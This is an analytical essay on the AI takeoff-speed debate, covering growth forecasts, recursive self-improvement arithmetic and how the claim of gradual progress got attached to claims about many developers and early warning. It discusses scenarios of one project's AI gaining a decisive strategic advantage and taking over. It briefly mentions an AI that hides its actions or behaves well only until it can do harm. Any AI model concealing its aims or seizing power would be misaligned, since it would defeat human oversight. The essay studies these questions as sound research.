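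Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of this kind from many separate tasks, in which the tasks that machines can't yet do are "weak links" that hold back the rest. They attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their modest preliminary forecasts of output about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100.

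In Jones's fastest scenario, growth rises to 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). At that rate output doubles in a little under six years, slower than Christiano's four-year doubling. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

The same problem can arise inside AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how the tasks that only people can do take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually set its pace, which economists call the Baumol effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews this literature and includes a model in which growth can run away despite these bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

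If AI takes over the remaining bottleneck tasks a few at a time, growth rises in stages and the world has a good chance of passing Christiano's test. If it takes over the last important ones together, output could stay near its old trend for years and then rise sharply, as in the second column of the table, even though the AI itself improved smoothly.

AI could become dangerous before the last bottleneck to growth is removed. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harms forward, because breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software could add little to total output and still help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab. Jones, an economist who expects growth to stay moderate for a long time, thus lends some support to Kokotajlo's worry.

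### The word "slow"

Many readers took "slow takeoff" to mean one that was far off or would last a long time. LessWrong writer Raemon had made the same mistake for years. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), he argued that a smooth takeoff might well finish earlier than a sharp one, because people would use AI to improve AI throughout rather than seriously doing so only near the end. He proposed the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead, and worried that policymakers who heard "slow" would think they had plenty of time. One commenter had seen slow takeoff as a reason for optimism, since people could fix problems as AI gradually grew more powerful.

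The forecaster Tom Davidson disliked the word as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and would be clearly superhuman within another year. The blog compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

### World growth in 2026

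The International Monetary Fund published its latest forecasts in October, in the *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the IMF expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF says the AI boom is offsetting damage from expensive oil and gas. But much of the boom's effect on growth comes from spending on chips and data centres, which adds to output whether or not the resulting AI makes anyone more productive. The IMF, quoted by Hou (2026) in Yicai, says it remains to be seen whether this demand will raise productivity.

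Neither of Christiano's doublings has begun to show in the figures for world output. We can infer little from this about how capable AI is, because growth slowed between 2025 and 2026 while METR's measurements of AI rose steeply. It also does little to settle the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because both expected AI to have only a small effect on total output until fairly near the end.

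The figures do limit how soon the world could pass the test. The IMF forecasts 3.4% growth for 2027. If its forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, output would have to grow about 37% in 2028 and again in 2029 to double over the four years to the end of 2029. Without such growth, if an AI began a one-year doubling of world output before 2030, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, however small the steps that led to that AI. Kokotajlo expected a fast takeoff in this sense because he thought superintelligence was only a few years away, too soon for weaker systems to double the economy first.

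## The argument that a slightly weaker AI comes first

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is based on world output, but he expects one because somebody usually builds a weaker version of a technology before a stronger one.

Yudkowsky quotes the 2018 argument at length in his commentary in Yudkowsky and Christiano. Its first premise is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one. Its second premise is that the slightly worse AI would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both are true, the incredibly intelligent AI arrives in a world that its precursor has already changed, and its builders gain only what it adds beyond that precursor.

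The first premise can hold while the second fails. The R-7 missile had many precursors, but none could carry a weapon across the Atlantic, so the R-7 was centuries ahead of the trend. Christiano thought such cases were unusual and that the argument had a great record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

### Most of the technology, little of the effect

Yudkowsky accepts the first premise. He expects that, whatever happens, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, the pile was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but those prototypes were not planes that flew 80% slower.

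He denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also points out that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. By his reckoning, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet no chimpanzee has travelled 10% of the way to the Moon.

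Yudkowsky said the argument conflates a system's technology, its intelligence and its effect on the world. A system might have 19 of 20 critical insights and be nowhere near 95% as intelligent as one that has all 20. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, contained little new AI technology, he said, yet it broke the trend in Go-playing strength. A system's effect need not be proportional to its intelligence either, since an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to do nothing suspicious at all. Yudkowsky stressed that these scenarios were only examples, meant to show that the second premise doesn't follow from the first. He is right about that, so anyone who uses the second premise has to support it separately.

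His commercial examples against Christiano are weaker than they look. A company's market value depends on what its rivals offer, so an online shop 95% as good as Amazon might sell very little and still serve its few customers nearly as well. Usefulness can therefore rise smoothly while market share jumps. But this distinction only partly answers the objection, because military power is also relative, and an army with slightly worse weapons may lose everything.

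Christiano's most direct answer in the 2021 conversation was that if some system can improve itself explosively within a day, a system years earlier could have done it within a month and would have gone first. By the same reasoning, an even slower explosion would have come before that one, so the first explosion should be about as slow as an explosion can be. This argument works if there is a full range of systems from slow to fast and somebody is willing to run each of them. Yudkowsky doubts that the range exists, mainly because of how far humans outstripped chimpanzees.

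### What evolution wanted from chimpanzees

Christiano regarded this comparison as the best argument against his view. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only a few million years ago, and human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains, with few obvious differences in design. If the AI that comes just before a very powerful one is like a chimpanzee next to a human, it will be nearly useless, and the second premise is false.

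He replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. A chimpanzee's success hardly depends on designing tools, doing science or building up a culture. Simple changes might make chimpanzees far better at all three, but there was little selection pressure for them. Natural selection does not favor skills just because distant descendants will need them. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain almost nothing from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group gains a great deal. Once circumstances changed and these skills became useful for survival and reproduction, evolution selected for them, and humans appeared to advance suddenly.

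AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful from the start. If they had a system with a chimpanzee's general ability, they would make it as useful as possible. Christiano thought the result would look nothing like an actual chimpanzee. He wrote that introducing it to the world of 2018 would almost certainly have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

AI Impacts gave the same reply in its 2018 list of arguments for a jump, and added that humans may owe their success more to language and shared innovation than to better individual brains. The list also covers a version of the argument based on brain size, which says that a modest increase in computing hardware might bring a huge increase in ability. AI Impacts replied that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve performance, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any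 given level of performance.

Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution didn't train humans to build reactors either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains later proved capable of nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Because natural selection adds a few genes at a time, he inferred that there must be some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind that opens up many fields at once, and that an AI project could come across a similar change. Christiano explains why the jump in human evolution may have been an accident of what evolution was selecting for, but his explanation doesn't rule out an AI project finding such a change.

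In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that the reply depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and the second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He gave the first a probability of about 50% and the second about 30%, and described both numbers as very rough.

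Ngo's doubts about the first claim involve how accurately skills are copied. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through about 1/(1 − *p*) learners before somebody gets it wrong. That is ten learners at 90% accuracy, twenty at 95%, and a hundred at 99%. If a species' memory and social skills improved steadily, culture would be of little value to it for a long time and then become enormously valuable quite quickly. In that case, the human leap would owe less to evolution not having selected for culture earlier, and steady effort might not have made the leap more gradual. Ngo gave a 40% chance that animals lack culture mainly because it is of little use to them without better general and social skills, and 45% that evolution simply didn't select for it, which is the explanation Christiano needs.

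On the second claim, Ngo noted that researchers overlook things too. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. Researchers also now choose a training task and let an automatic process adjust the AI system until it does well, rather than designing the details themselves. If they can't specify exactly the abilities they want, they may train for something easy to measure and hope that broader skills follow, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Human intelligence evolved in much the same indirect way.

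But Ngo also mentioned a difference between animals and AIs that favours Christiano. A wild animal has to do everything for itself or die, whereas people can make up for whatever an AI does badly. An AI with large gaps in its abilities can therefore be very valuable, and its value can grow as the gaps close. This is the best reason to expect a useful precursor, regardless of what evolution was selecting for, but it applies only while people and AIs work together.

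### A missing insight

Intelligence might also depend on one decisive idea that nobody has had yet. AI Impacts listed some reasons to think so, including that human intelligence evolved fairly quickly. If the idea is simple and valuable, whoever finds it could move from weak AI to strong AI in a single step.

AI Impacts replied that large jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. It also said that if researchers already have the essential method, they mostly just need enough hardware, which traditionally suggests steady progress. Christiano said that this kind of "secret sauce" didn't seem common in history, and asked for examples. Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Wright brothers' work on stability, AlphaGo, and AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes with an accuracy that shocked specialists.

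Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what AlphaGo showed. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over a field from individual programmers, and that even this one amounted to only a few years of progress. In his view, finding a missing trick can transform a project that is far behind, but the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. He therefore expected jumps to become smaller as investment grew, and said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research grew tenfold in a single year.

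Ngo thought that growing computing power could either smooth out the effect of new ideas or magnify it. If ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, steady growth in hardware makes up for a missing idea until someone finds it. If ideas mainly help researchers use more computing power, researchers who find an idea late can apply it to far more hardware, which produces a larger jump. He suspected that AI was moving towards the second pattern.

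### Thresholds that are worth a lot to cross

Steady technical progress can still have sudden results if it has little effect below some level. For example, a gradually improving boat may one day be able to reach the next island. Christiano and AI Impacts gave the general reply that people put effort into crossing a valuable threshold until crossing it costs nearly as much as it is worth.

AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Suppose guns now fire at 100 metres a second and are worth $100 each. A gun just past the threshold would be worth $10,000, so a manufacturer would spend almost that much to make one. The first such guns appear early and are extremely expensive, so their buyers are only slightly better off than before. Bullet speed therefore jumps without a similar jump in value for money.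 Nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since they were a huge jump in explosive power for their weight but not obviously in destruction per dollar.

Christiano applied similar reasoning to universality, the ability to learn more or less anything given enough time. If universality is very valuable, he argued, designers will give up speed and spend more to get it as early as possible, so the first AI to have it will be slow, expensive and weaker than a person.

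The reply depends on people knowing roughly where the threshold is and being able to cross it by spending more. It also addresses value for money but not power. A country that pays $10,000 for each fast gun still has fast guns when its neighbour has none. Yudkowsky found Christiano's description of the first universal AI quite plausible, but asked what would happen when its developers gave it a hundred times more computing power. He saw no reason why it should take several years for that to produce something dangerous. Such an AI might also have abilities that early humans lacked, such as fluent programming.

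There might also be a threshold at the human level, where a slight improvement turns an AI that is worth little into one that can replace a worker. AI Impacts answered that people vary widely in skill and jobs consist of many tasks, so AI will overtake different people at different tasks at different times.

### AI that improves AI

Christiano answered the self-improvement argument the same way he answered the others, by saying that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback doesn't work this way even in simple models. He returned to his 2008 comparison with a nuclear reactor and contrasted a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 with one of 1.001.

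The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. After *n* generations, one neutron becomes, on average, *k*^*n*. If *k* is 0.999, about 0.00005 neutrons remain after 10,000 generations, so the chain has almost certainly died out. If *k* is 1.001, there are about 22,000. A 0.2% increase in the factor makes the result nearly 500 million times larger because the difference compounds at every generation. The factor can pass smoothly through 1, but the outcome changes suddenly there, from every chain dying out to neutrons multiplying until something stops them.

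For AI, the factor would be how many further improvements each improvement lets the AI make. An AI slightly below the critical value still needs people to supply new ideas, while one slightly above it doesn't.

Christiano can use the same arithmetic. Suppose that human researchers supply one improvement a month and that each improvement lets the AI make *k* more the following month. Progress then settles at 1/(1 − *k*) improvements a month, the same formula as for the chain of learners, which gives two a month when *k* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. People would see AI double the speed of research, and later multiply it by ten, before the process could run without them. But they would see this only if *k* rose slowly. At 0.99, half of the full effect takes about 69 months to build up, and if *k* jumped from 0.5 in one model to 1.5 in the next, people would not see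 the speedups in between.

Above the critical point, the speed of growth depends on the length of a generation. Neutron generations are extremely short, so a reactor with a factor slightly above 1 can go out of control in seconds. If a generation of AI improvements took a month, a factor of 1.001 would double the pace of progress about once every 58 years. A sudden explosion needs a factor well above 1, very short generations, or both. Yudkowsky's scenarios involve short generations, with an AI that thinks some thoughts 10,000 times faster than a person.

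The factor may not stay above 1, either. *the low hanging fruit of ai self improvement* describes the process as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each kind of work that helps build the next AI. At the bottom of a curve, the AI is too weak to help. In the middle, each unit of intelligence put in produces more than one unit in return, and near the top, further gains become very hard to find. How far the process runs depends on how many curves there are and how closely they follow one another.

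Christiano later wrote that he didn't consider the critical value a key threshold. He expected AI to become good at AI research at about the same time as other work, and to share that research with people for some years. In the 2021 conversation he suggested measuring when AI first doubles the overall speed of AI research. He said another doubling might follow after six months, and then another after three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to twelve months, so in theory research would become infinitely fast within a year of the first doubling. Physical limits would prevent this, but even his smooth version of takeoff is very steep. He also allowed for a sudden takeoff if people were unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research and then one day became willing.

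In 2018, AI Impacts was less persuaded by the feedback argument. It noted that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate everything else, but said it would take the argument seriously if a quantitative model predicted very fast growth. In 2023, Tom Davidson built such a model for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and used it to forecast a three-year takeoff.

Davidson measured progress in "effective compute", the computation used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. Assuming at first that AI gave no help with research, he estimated that effective compute would grow about threefold a year, so the gap would take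 about eight years to cross. A more careful treatment of human investment raised that to about twelve years. When he let AI automate part of the research, the estimate fell to about five years.

He then ran the model many times with different assumptions. The median period was three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve and a half years. So feedback can shorten the period a great deal without any jump in capability. He thought superintelligence would follow within a year, because software for training AI was already doubling in efficiency about once a year and AI workers would multiply the research effort more than tenfold.

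This AI workforce could be so large because training an AI takes far more computation than running a copy of it. In one of Davidson's examples, a tenth of the hardware that trained a human-level AI could run about 100 million copies. If doubling the software's efficiency took one researcher four million years, these copies could do it in about two weeks, assuming they could divide the work perfectly. Davidson's own figure was about a month. AI Impacts had already considered whether easy copying could cause a jump in AI progress. It replied that all software can be copied, and that each new program normally replaces a slightly worse one that already had many copies.

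The model is limited as evidence for Christiano's argument because Davidson assumed that AI improves continuously within the present approach to machine learning, so its results could never show the effect of a missing insight. He knew this, and his personal estimates gave more weight to very short takeoffs than the model did, with a 10% chance of one lasting less than four months.

When Christiano published the argument in 2018, he thought AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, and AI speeding up its own development was mostly a prediction. It is now part of ordinary work. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* describes developers using AI to filter training data, write better code and set up experiments. It distinguishes this faster model development from the models' wider economic effects, which depend on other bottlenecks. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan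 Lambert writes that AI tools are abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs, but he still doesn't expect a fast takeoff. METR's shorter doubling times for AI abilities fit with AI helping to build AI, but higher spending could have the same effect. Either way, AI that is mediocre at improving AI did come first, as Christiano predicted, though it's still an open question how long AI will take to become great at it.

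### A kind of AI that nobody has built yet

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, offered a new version of the missing-insight argument in 2025. He doesn't expect large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, to become superintelligent. He thinks a different and far more efficient kind of AI is possible, one that works more like the human brain.

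Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system. Its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with no change to that design. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that nobody has found it yet.

He estimates that once AI of this kind does anything impressive, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. By his account, the forecast *AI 2027* puts the corresponding gap at millions of person-years. He expects at most two years between the point where the new method seems irrelevant and the arrival of superintelligence, and he doesn't rule out getting from one to the other in a single training run. He guesses that training would need roughly the computing power of one gaming graphics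 card.

The estimate depends on a difference in how language models and brain-like AI learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate an enormous amount of human writing. A brain-like AI would have to work out most things for itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time, especially beside existing language models. Byrnes thinks that whatever could stop it from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from becoming useful, so by the time it could do valuable work that language models couldn't, it would have overcome nearly every obstacle to superintelligence. His conclusion doesn't depend on self-improvement, although he expects it could shorten the period further.

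Byrnes directly disputed Christiano's second premise, arguing that weaker versions of the new AI exist but do almost nothing that anyone cares about. One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes replied that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time. He conceded that this is rare when there is a lot of money to be made, but gave wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as examples.

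Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied with a version of Christiano's argument. He argued that people would have a poor version of the new method before a good one, and would probably combine it with language models, so its early gains would add to existing trends. They would also run it on huge clusters of computers long before it was efficient enough to run on a graphics card. He expected someone to have used it to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before it reached that efficiency. He also said that a thirty-page guide could convey much of the core of modern language models, yet getting from that core to present systems took years of work.

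Another participant argued that the brain can't be an all-or-nothing machine, because evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a long series of cruder engines that worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain might also have nothing that works until they finish, even though the brain evolved through simpler brains that worked.

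Byrnes draws two conclusions from his one premise about the short distance to superintelligence: there will probably be a single winner, and nobody will have deployed the new AI beforehand. He expects superintelligence to arrive while its developers are still testing and exploring, in a world not wildly different from today's. He also thinks it will be hard to prevent the first such AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because it will become powerful enough to overwhelm or outbid everyone else before they can catch up. This advantage doesn't depend on scarce resources, since he expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such an AI once the method is known.

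## How three further claims were attached to gradual progress

After 2018 many people reasoned in the opposite direction from Byrnes. They expected no jump, so they expected many developers near the frontier, wide use of weaker AI, and early warning of its failures. The conclusion about many developers follows only if no single developer can win without a jump. AI Impacts stated a similar premise in 2018, with a hedge.

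### Two days in February 2018

AI Impacts published its list of arguments on 23 February 2018. Near the top, it wrote that a discontinuity on the way to AGI lends itself to one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, to a single important "deployment" event, and to other very sudden and surprising events. It added that "Arguably, the first two require some large discontinuity" and concluded that the importance of planning for those two outcomes depended on how likely a discontinuity was.

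If that sentence is true, gradual progress rules out a decisive strategic advantage. But AI Impacts gave no argument for it, and spent the rest of the page on whether a jump was likely. The sentence is also ambiguous, because AI Impacts was talking about a discontinuity "by some measure". On a broad reading, suddenly becoming able to take over the world counts as a discontinuity, so the sentence is close to true by definition. Smooth progress in AI capability then doesn't rule out a decisive strategic advantage, since, as AI Impacts noted in its discussion of thresholds, steady technical gains might produce a sudden change in the ability to take over the world. On a narrow reading, AI capability itself has to jump first. This is an empirical claim, and Bostrom's two projects six months apart look like a counterexample.

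Even on the narrow reading, AI Impacts claimed less than people later took from it. If nobody has a decisive strategic advantage, there might be two developers near the frontier or twenty. A few governments might still use their best AI in secret even if there is no single deployment event. AI Impacts also left "other very sudden and surprising events" out of the sentence about what requires a discontinuity, so it never said that gradual progress would prevent surprises.

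Katja Grace announced the list on the organisation's blog the next day, in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018). She began by asking whether advanced AI would let some small group of people or AI systems take over the world, and offered the list as the start of an answer. She thought somebody could take over "without a step change in anything", although this seemed less likely, and she left the arguments for another time. So within a day the claim had weakened from "require" to "make more likely".

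The difference matters for the planning advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large jump has a 10% chance of happening and that somebody takes over in half of those cases. If a takeover requires a jump, its total probability is 5%, and showing that jumps are rare would remove most of the worry. If somebody also takes over in 5% of the cases without a jump, the total is 9.5%, and nearly half of it comes from gradual progress.

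Christiano opened his essay, published the same day as Grace's post, by saying that futurists had long argued over whether AGI would look like a breakthrough within a small group or like a continuous acceleration across "the broader economy or a large firm". This contrast ties the shape of progress to where it happens. It leaves out steady acceleration within a small group and a breakthrough that reaches everyone at once, so a reader who learned the terms from it could easily take "slow takeoff" to mean a widely shared one. But a large firm is one developer, so the contrast doesn't imply that a slow takeoff would involve many. His test based on world output doesn't imply this either, because one company could supply all the AI behind a four-year doubling.

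Christiano did commit himself to the wide use of weaker AI. In a short summary posted on the forum LessWrong, he said he pictured AGI arriving in a world where everything was already going crazy, while other people pictured a world much like 2018 except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He based this on his second premise, that a slightly weaker AI would have almost as large an effect, rather than on a smooth capability curve. As for early warning, he expected people to have some time to respond but warned that they could easily waste it.

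### The first readers

One LessWrong commenter welcomed Christiano's framing because talk of a slow takeoff usually came with a vague sense that nobody needed to worry, since ordinary institutions would handle it. For that reader, at least, the essay weakened a link that others had already made between slow takeoff and safety.

Another commenter assumed that a sufficiently slow takeoff would produce several competing superintelligences, and saw this as a reason for pessimism. The commenter argued that some of them would probably be hostile, so a safe AI would have to withstand rivals of similar strength, whereas in a fast takeoff it would only have to stop humans from building such rivals. Christiano agreed that neither kind of takeoff was strictly easier to survive, but did not address the assumption that there would be several superintelligences, which is the strongest form of the claim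 about many developers.

A third commenter proposed splitting the debate into two questions: how large a lead one team needs for a decisive strategic advantage, and how much time people have to solve the hard problems of alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want). The commenter suggested measuring each in both calendar time and doublings of the economy. A six-month lead is about a fiftieth of a doubling if the world economy grows at 3% a year, half a doubling if it doubles every year, and six doublings if it doubles every month.

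The commenter imagined a forecaster, Alice, who expects growth to accelerate and large AI projects to have a big advantage, but also expects people to keep AI under control fairly easily. Alice has a "fast" view of both the lead and the time for alignment when they are measured by the calendar. When they are measured in doublings, only her view of the lead is fast, and her view of the time for alignment is slow. Christiano, whom others later cited for all the claims together, replied in 2018 that both ways of separating them were useful. He added that the question about alignment was a family of questions, each about the time between some event and some task that people must finish before disaster.

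Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that the "gradual" side included more than one position. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed with Christiano about whether something nearly as capable as AGI would come first, and with Hanson about whether AGI would be a distinct product, invented at a particular time and place.

### The Industrial Revolution as a model

Christiano's essay reached many people who worked on AI risk. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that it seemed to have been "pretty influential" in shifting views. He made the comment in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online Q&A about his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

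By September 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo had heard a much larger claim on several occasions. People told him, roughly, that the original picture, in which one project's AI explodes by itself and gains a decisive strategic advantage, was very unrealistic (Kokotajlo 2019). They argued that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project can hardly out-invent the rest of the world combined. They said to expect something like the Industrial Revolution instead, with continuous growth spread over many projects that share their advances through trade and theft. Nobody would gain a decisive strategic advantage, they said, because others would always be close behind, and coalitions would form against the leader.

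Kokotajlo marked this as a paraphrase and wrote that its supporters often cited Christiano. He didn't attribute it to Christiano himself. The week before, he had heard Christiano say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". That remark was about pace, and the paraphrase adds claims about who will own the results, how ideas will spread, and how the weaker parties will behave.

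The argument Kokotajlo heard treats the features of the older picture (one AI, one project, no outside help, total victory) as inseparable. It gives a reason to doubt a sudden jump and then replaces every feature with its opposite. AI Impacts had evidence that jumps are rare but had collected none on coalitions or on how fast AI companies' ideas leak, so those parts need other support. The paraphrase also states only one of the three further claims. It contains nothing about whether failures will come early enough to learn from, and wide use of weaker AI is only implied by the comparison with industrial growth.

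The Industrial Revolution offers different lessons about power depending on which countries are compared. Kokotajlo observed that several great powers stayed near the leading edge and kept one another in check, which supports the claim about many developers. He also observed that this handful of countries carved up most of the world between them. Britain had close rivals in France and Germany but an overwhelming advantage over the places it colonised. Kokotajlo accepted the slogan for the sake of argument and still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would build a lead on undisclosed ideas and become able to take over.

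### Definitions that contain the conclusion

Also in 2019, Matthew Barnett wrote *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* to clear up several confusions. He preferred "continuous" to "slow" because he cared more about whether one project could break the earlier trend than about how many years a takeoff would last. His example was a family of image generators that made crude black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photographic ones by late 2018. Progress was fast, but each paper improved only a little on the one before.

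Barnett defined continuous takeoff as the development of powerful AI roughly in line with past progress. He then restated this to mean that "a single project" never jumps ahead and creates an AI much more competent than any earlier project's. The restatement shifts the definition from the overall trend to individual projects, so a reader who remembers only the restatement may think that continuous takeoff excludes a lone leader by definition.

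Gradual progress doesn't prevent one developer from getting far ahead of the others. Suppose the best AI in the world doubles in capability every year, and one company builds every record-setting system while its nearest rival stays three years behind. Progress is smooth, yet the leader's AI is eight times as capable as the rival's. Barnett acknowledged that a nation or corporation might still pull far ahead in a continuous takeoff. He compared AI with rifles, which improved a little every decade and still gave the countries that could make them a large advantage over those that couldn't.

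Later in the same post, while arguing that developers could deal with misbehaving systems as they appeared, Barnett relied on the stronger claim that no individual system would have more power than all earlier projects combined. Whether that holds depends on how steep the curve is. If each new system is *g* times as powerful as the last, and power simply adds up, a long line of earlier systems has a combined power of 1/(*g* − 1) times the newest one's. The earlier systems together are twice as powerful as the newest at *g* = 1.5 but only half as powerful at *g* = 3, although the trend may be just as regular. Real power doesn't add up so neatly, and people might run many copies of the older systems, but a continuous trend alone doesn't determine whether the newest system is more powerful than the earlier ones combined.

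Time to respond entered the definition in a similar way during an interview. In August 2019, AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah stressed that by slow takeoff he didn't necessarily mean slow in calendar time, but something more like gradual. His interviewer, Asya Bergal, suggested the phrase an "enough time for us to correct things" takeoff. Shah agreed and described an AI twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, then four times, without a jump to ten thousand times.

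But AI could go from two to three to four over three years or over three weeks. If a gradual takeoff means one with enough time for corrections, then it leaves enough time by definition, and evidence of small steps between systems would no longer be enough to show that takeoff will be gradual.

### What the summaries left out

Shah himself argued that in a gradual takeoff, people can correct AI systems while using them. He thought the systems would probably fail in ways short of extinction before they failed in ways that cause it, and that researchers would learn from those failures rather than just patch the visible symptom and release the system again. He was fairly confident that several people would reject this last claim. He also said he would be surprised if the first human-level AI gave anyone something close to a decisive strategic advantage, though he was less sure about AI hundreds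 of times more capable. Shah therefore connected gradual progress with early warning, and less firmly with the absence of a single winner, but he stated the extra premises.

His optimism depended heavily on takeoff being gradual. He estimated, very roughly by his own description, a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those most concerned about the long-term future did nothing more. But if AI went from below human level to vastly superhuman within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%. These estimates are consistent only if he gave such a fast takeoff at most about a 14% chance, since 70% of 14% is roughly the entire 10% risk he allowed, leaving none for gradual takeoffs.

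A week later, Christiano gave AI Impacts other reasons for his optimism. The summary of his reasons in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* doesn't mention the speed of takeoff. He described several "saving throws", or separate ways for things to turn out well after something has gone wrong. There might be no serious alignment problem, or people might cope with it by trying, solve it on paper in advance, or decline to build AI that destroys what they value. He put the odds that a non-trivial problem exists at about two to one, and gave researchers at least a one-in-three chance of solving it on paper beforehand. Overall, he guessed that alignment failures reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%.

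Christiano expected evidence to "roll in" as AI became more powerful, including perhaps the first AI that behaves well only until it can do harm. He said this evidence could change his mind in either direction. Anyone who cited him as saying that gradual progress makes AI safe attributed to him an argument much closer to Shah's.

Shah's argument became shorter with each retelling. On 31 October 2019, the day AI Impacts published the transcript, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) reported that Shah saw a 90% chance that AI systems would "be safe" without additional intervention. Shah's figure in the interview was narrower. It was about extinction, and it covered only the danger from AI that pursues goals other than people's own. Bergal did keep the two main premises separate, writing that Shah's optimism rested largely on gradual development and on researchers correcting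 problems as they came up.

A few months after the interviews, Shah summarised four of them in the Alignment Newsletter: his own, Christiano's, Hanson's and one with the AI researcher Adam Gleave. He found that all four men thought discontinuities relatively unlikely, were more hopeful about solving the problem later with better evidence, and expected the field to try to fix it. Shah didn't say that the first view implied the other two, but he did say that three of his own arguments would be quite weak in a discontinuous takeoff. Those arguments therefore need gradual progress, though it may not be enough to establish them. The men's forecasts also differed widely, with Hanson thinking AGI was probably centuries away and Shah giving it an even chance within twenty years.

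In the online discussion, one reader proposed a shorter summary of the optimistic view: without a foom, people will be able to iterate, and that's probably enough. Another objected that continuous progress isn't necessarily slow. The shorter summary also left out that researchers have to notice each failure and understand its cause.

A later AI-generated abstract of Christiano's essay, in an online bibliography, changed the meaning of "slow". It ends by saying that the development of AGI will be "a slow process", the misreading that Raemon warned about.

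### Keeping the questions apart

In 2020, several people separated claims that others had joined. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel 2020) divided the fast-takeoff view into two hypotheses. Under "sudden emergence", a long series of AI systems with little effect on the world ends in a jump to an extremely capable one. Under "explosive aftermath", capability rises very quickly once AGI exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes the first as a discontinuity to AGI and the second as a discontinuity from AGI, and notes that people who say "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which they mean.

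Christiano rejected sudden emergence but not very rapid progress afterwards. He told 80,000 Hours that people working on alignment broadly agreed progress would already have exploded by the time AI reached human level. His gradual view was mainly about the years before that. Explosive progress could easily follow gradual emergence, in which case several developers might be close together during the approach to AGI and far apart soon after it. People who used the gradual view to predict the number of developers often didn't say which period they meant.

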